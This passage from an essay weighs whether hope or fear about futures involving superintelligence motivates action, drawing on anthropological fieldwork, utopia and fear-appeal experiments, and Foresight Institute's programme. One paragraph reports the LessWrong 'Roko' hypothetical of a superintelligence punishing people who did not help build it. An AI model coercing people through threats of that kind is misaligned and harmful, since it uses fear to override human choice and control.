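People who feel powerless may also be partly right. If a few companies and governments decide when to build superintelligence, a hopeful citizen still has very little say. Beard's emphasis on cooperation is a partial answer, since people who can do nothing separately may be able to change a law together. Whether they can do so in time depends on politics, and being hopeful does not guarantee it.

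### Hope and despair as stories

People can act on a story about the future whether or not it is likely to come true. In *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Singler and Watts (2024) suggest viewing AI as a millenarian project, like the movements that await a second coming, because its ultimate goal of matching human intelligence always seems to lie in the future. Singler, an anthropologist, had earlier studied two groups with strong expectations about AI and described one as an example of existential hope and the other of existential despair.

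She found hope at a two-day conference in Britain for transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. Between 50 and 60 people attended on the busier day, with about four men for every woman. One speaker wanted to phase out suffering by altering people so that they would be happier from birth. Their descendants might no longer be recognisably human and might leave the earth, which was spoken of as disposable.

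Her example of despair comes from LessWrong, an online forum about rational thinking. In 2010 a member called Roko argued that a future superintelligence might punish everyone who knew it was possible but did not help create it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, banned the topic and wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers.

Singler thinks that anxiety about the present lies behind both visions of the future. Both also resemble older religious prophecies, one of perfected bodies and the other of eternal punishment, and both imply how people should act now. The conference speaker told an audience of young academics that writing journal articles was not enough. Years after Roko's post, a Twitter user who had heard of the idea wrote that they would rather not have children than expose them to such an AI.

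Her fieldwork shows what these communities say and ask of each other, but it cannot show how many people obey. A resemblance to religion does not make a prediction false, but it does suggest that a hopeful story may gain followers for reasons that have little to do with its probability, which the 2015 concept was supposed to measure.

### What happens when people imagine an ideal society?

Psychologists have tested whether visions of good futures motivate people. *Functions of Utopia* (Fernando and colleagues, 2018) reports three studies that start from the sociologist Ruth Levitas's account, in which a utopia can inspire people to change their society, make them more critical of it, or console them with a pleasant place to escape to in their imagination.

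Their first study surveyed 341 people in the United States and Britain. Those who were keener on thinking about ideal societies were more willing to work for social change, but also found escapist daydreaming more appealing. These correlations do not show that utopian thinking causes either, since imaginative people may simply enjoy both utopian and escapist daydreams.

The second study was an experiment with 201 Americans. Three groups described their ideal society in writing before answering the questions, and a fourth only answered the questions. The three writing groups had slightly different instructions, but their scores did not differ significantly, so they can be combined.

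| Average score | No utopia | After describing a utopia |
|---|---|---|
| Wish to act for social change | 4.34 | 4.76 |
| Satisfaction with society | 3.18 | 2.61 |
| Belief that the present system is fair | 3.75 | 3.15 |
| Appeal of escapist daydreaming | 4.24 | 4.34 (not a significant difference) |

The wish to act includes wanting to talk to family and friends about the need for change, donate money and volunteer. The standardised effect size for this wish is 0.34, which is fairly small. If one picked a person at random from each group, the one who had described a utopia would score higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

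A group that writes nothing is a weak comparison, because writing about anything might have some effect. In the third study, with 197 Americans, the comparison groups wrote about an ordinary day or about society as it is. People who described a utopia still expressed a stronger wish to act, as did people who described the ideal society and then the present one. Those who described the present society first were no more motivated than the comparison groups.

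Fernando and colleagues conclude that utopias motivate people by making them contrast the ideal with reality. That is plausible, but people who described both the ideal society and the real one were no more motivated than those who described only the ideal. The researchers suggest that people may make the contrast without being asked, though something else may explain the effect. The average effect on the wish to act across all three studies is much larger, at 0.66, but it includes the correlations from the survey.

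### Does hope make people complacent?

Other experiments give some reason to fear that imagining a good future makes people complacent. Gabriele Oettingen and her colleagues have found that people who fantasise about their own success, such as better grades or weight loss, may try less hard to achieve it. Someone who has enjoyed the reward in imagination may feel less need to earn it. The utopia experiments are mildly reassuring, because participants became less satisfied with society and no more drawn to escapism. But they answered questions within minutes of the writing task, and complacency could take much longer to appear.

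Duettmann's "if we reach for them" and Beard's insistence on facing problems both answer the worry that hope makes people complacent, because they separate hope from the belief that all will be well. Someone who expects an excellent future to arrive by itself can reasonably relax, while someone who thinks it possible but unlikely without effort has a reason to work for it. Whether audiences notice the difference may depend on the vision they are offered.

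In *Greens or space invaders*, Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues compared two ready-made utopias. One was a green city with clean energy, plenty of wildlife and just enough for everyone to share. The other was a science-fiction city where robots and computers met almost every desire and everyone had access to wealth. A comparison group described an ordinary day in their own lives. Among the 124 participants, neither utopia had a significant average effect on the motivation to change society, though a study of that size could easily miss a small effect.

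The researchers then gave the participants a $1 bonus and let them donate some of it to charity. In the green group, people who liked the city more were more likely to give to the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation. The science-fiction group showed no such link. This is the only test of actual behaviour in either paper, and it does not show that the vision caused the donations. Someone who already cared about nature would probably have liked the green city and supported the Sierra Club anyway.

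A larger study, with 288 people, did find an average effect. Those who imagined the green city said they were more likely to do things like sign environmental petitions in the next year than those who imagined the science-fiction city or described an ordinary day. They were also more likely to think ordinary people could help bring about the city they had imagined. Fernando and colleagues suggest that people expect technology to advance whatever they do, and see little role in it for anyone but scientists. That attitude is sensible when a good event will probably happen by default, as Greaves's model implies.

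### Whom does the hope serve?

The result is awkward for Foresight Institute, whose *The Existential Hope Podcast* offers conversations about "positive, high-tech futures" with scientists, founders and philosophers, on subjects from AI to longer lives. For most listeners, that may be the less motivating kind of utopia. Scientists and founders are different because they can build the technology, but this raises another objection, that hope is a form of advertising. A company that wants to build superintelligence quickly has good reason to welcome vivid stories about the diseases superintelligence might cure. Bostrom's surgery analogy shows how large benefits for people alive today can become an argument for developing it quickly.

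In reply, the programme can point to scenarios that do not favour speed alone. One of its two AI Pathways depends on systems with limited agency. Anthony Aguirre, who lectures on existential risk in the course, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful AI. Hopeful visions therefore need not serve the people who sell the technology. But a listener who hears mostly about breakthroughs may still become impatient with any delay, and nobody has measured whether the programme makes people more or less willing to wait.

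### Would fear work better?

A dystopia can also guide people by showing them a condition to avoid, as *Utopia and Ideology in Cultural Dynamics* points out. Researchers have studied frightening messages much more than utopias. In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined results from 248 groups, totalling over 27,000 people, to see how such messages affected attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The average effect was 0.29, close to the effect of describing a utopia, though the outcomes differ too much for a direct comparison. Fear worked better when the message also included what people could do, and for actions needed only once. The researchers found no circumstances in which it backfired, which counts against the common claim that fear merely paralyses people.

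In a much larger experiment, the most effective intervention depended on the outcome measured. Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Helping people to see climate change as close to their own lives strengthened belief in it the most, by 2.3%. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6%. Content that provoked negative emotions increased willingness to share information on social media by 12.1%.

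The researchers also measured effort by letting participants work through a tedious task to have real trees planted. None of the 11 interventions made people do more of the task, and several made them do less, including the one that provoked negative emotions. Some people may have been tired from the exercise that came first. Judged by sharing alone, the negative-emotion intervention was the most successful, even though it reduced the only kind of help that took effort.

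### How far does the evidence reach?

None of these experiments was about extinction, lock-in or the long-term future, and most measured opinions or intentions shortly after a brief exercise. Reducing existential risk takes years of research or negotiation, or giving up a profitable product. The evidence that either hope or fear can produce that kind of effort is very weak. It is also harder to know what would help. A person who wants to help the environment can sign a petition, but someone moved by "Good Singularity" might try to slow AI down or speed it up.

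However, average scores may be the wrong test for a programme like Foresight's. Suppose 10,000 people take a course and only one in a thousand moves into useful work as a result. The average student would hardly change, so a survey would probably find no effect, but ten people would have new careers. If a $485,000 grant achieved that, each new career would have cost $48,500, which could be excellent value if the work was good.

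The institute could test this by randomly assigning applicants to start the course either immediately or two years later, then comparing what the two groups were doing just before the second group began. If only one student in a thousand changed direction, the trial would need tens of thousands of applicants. The fellowships have seven places a year, so a trial of them would take decades to give a clear answer unless their effect was very large.
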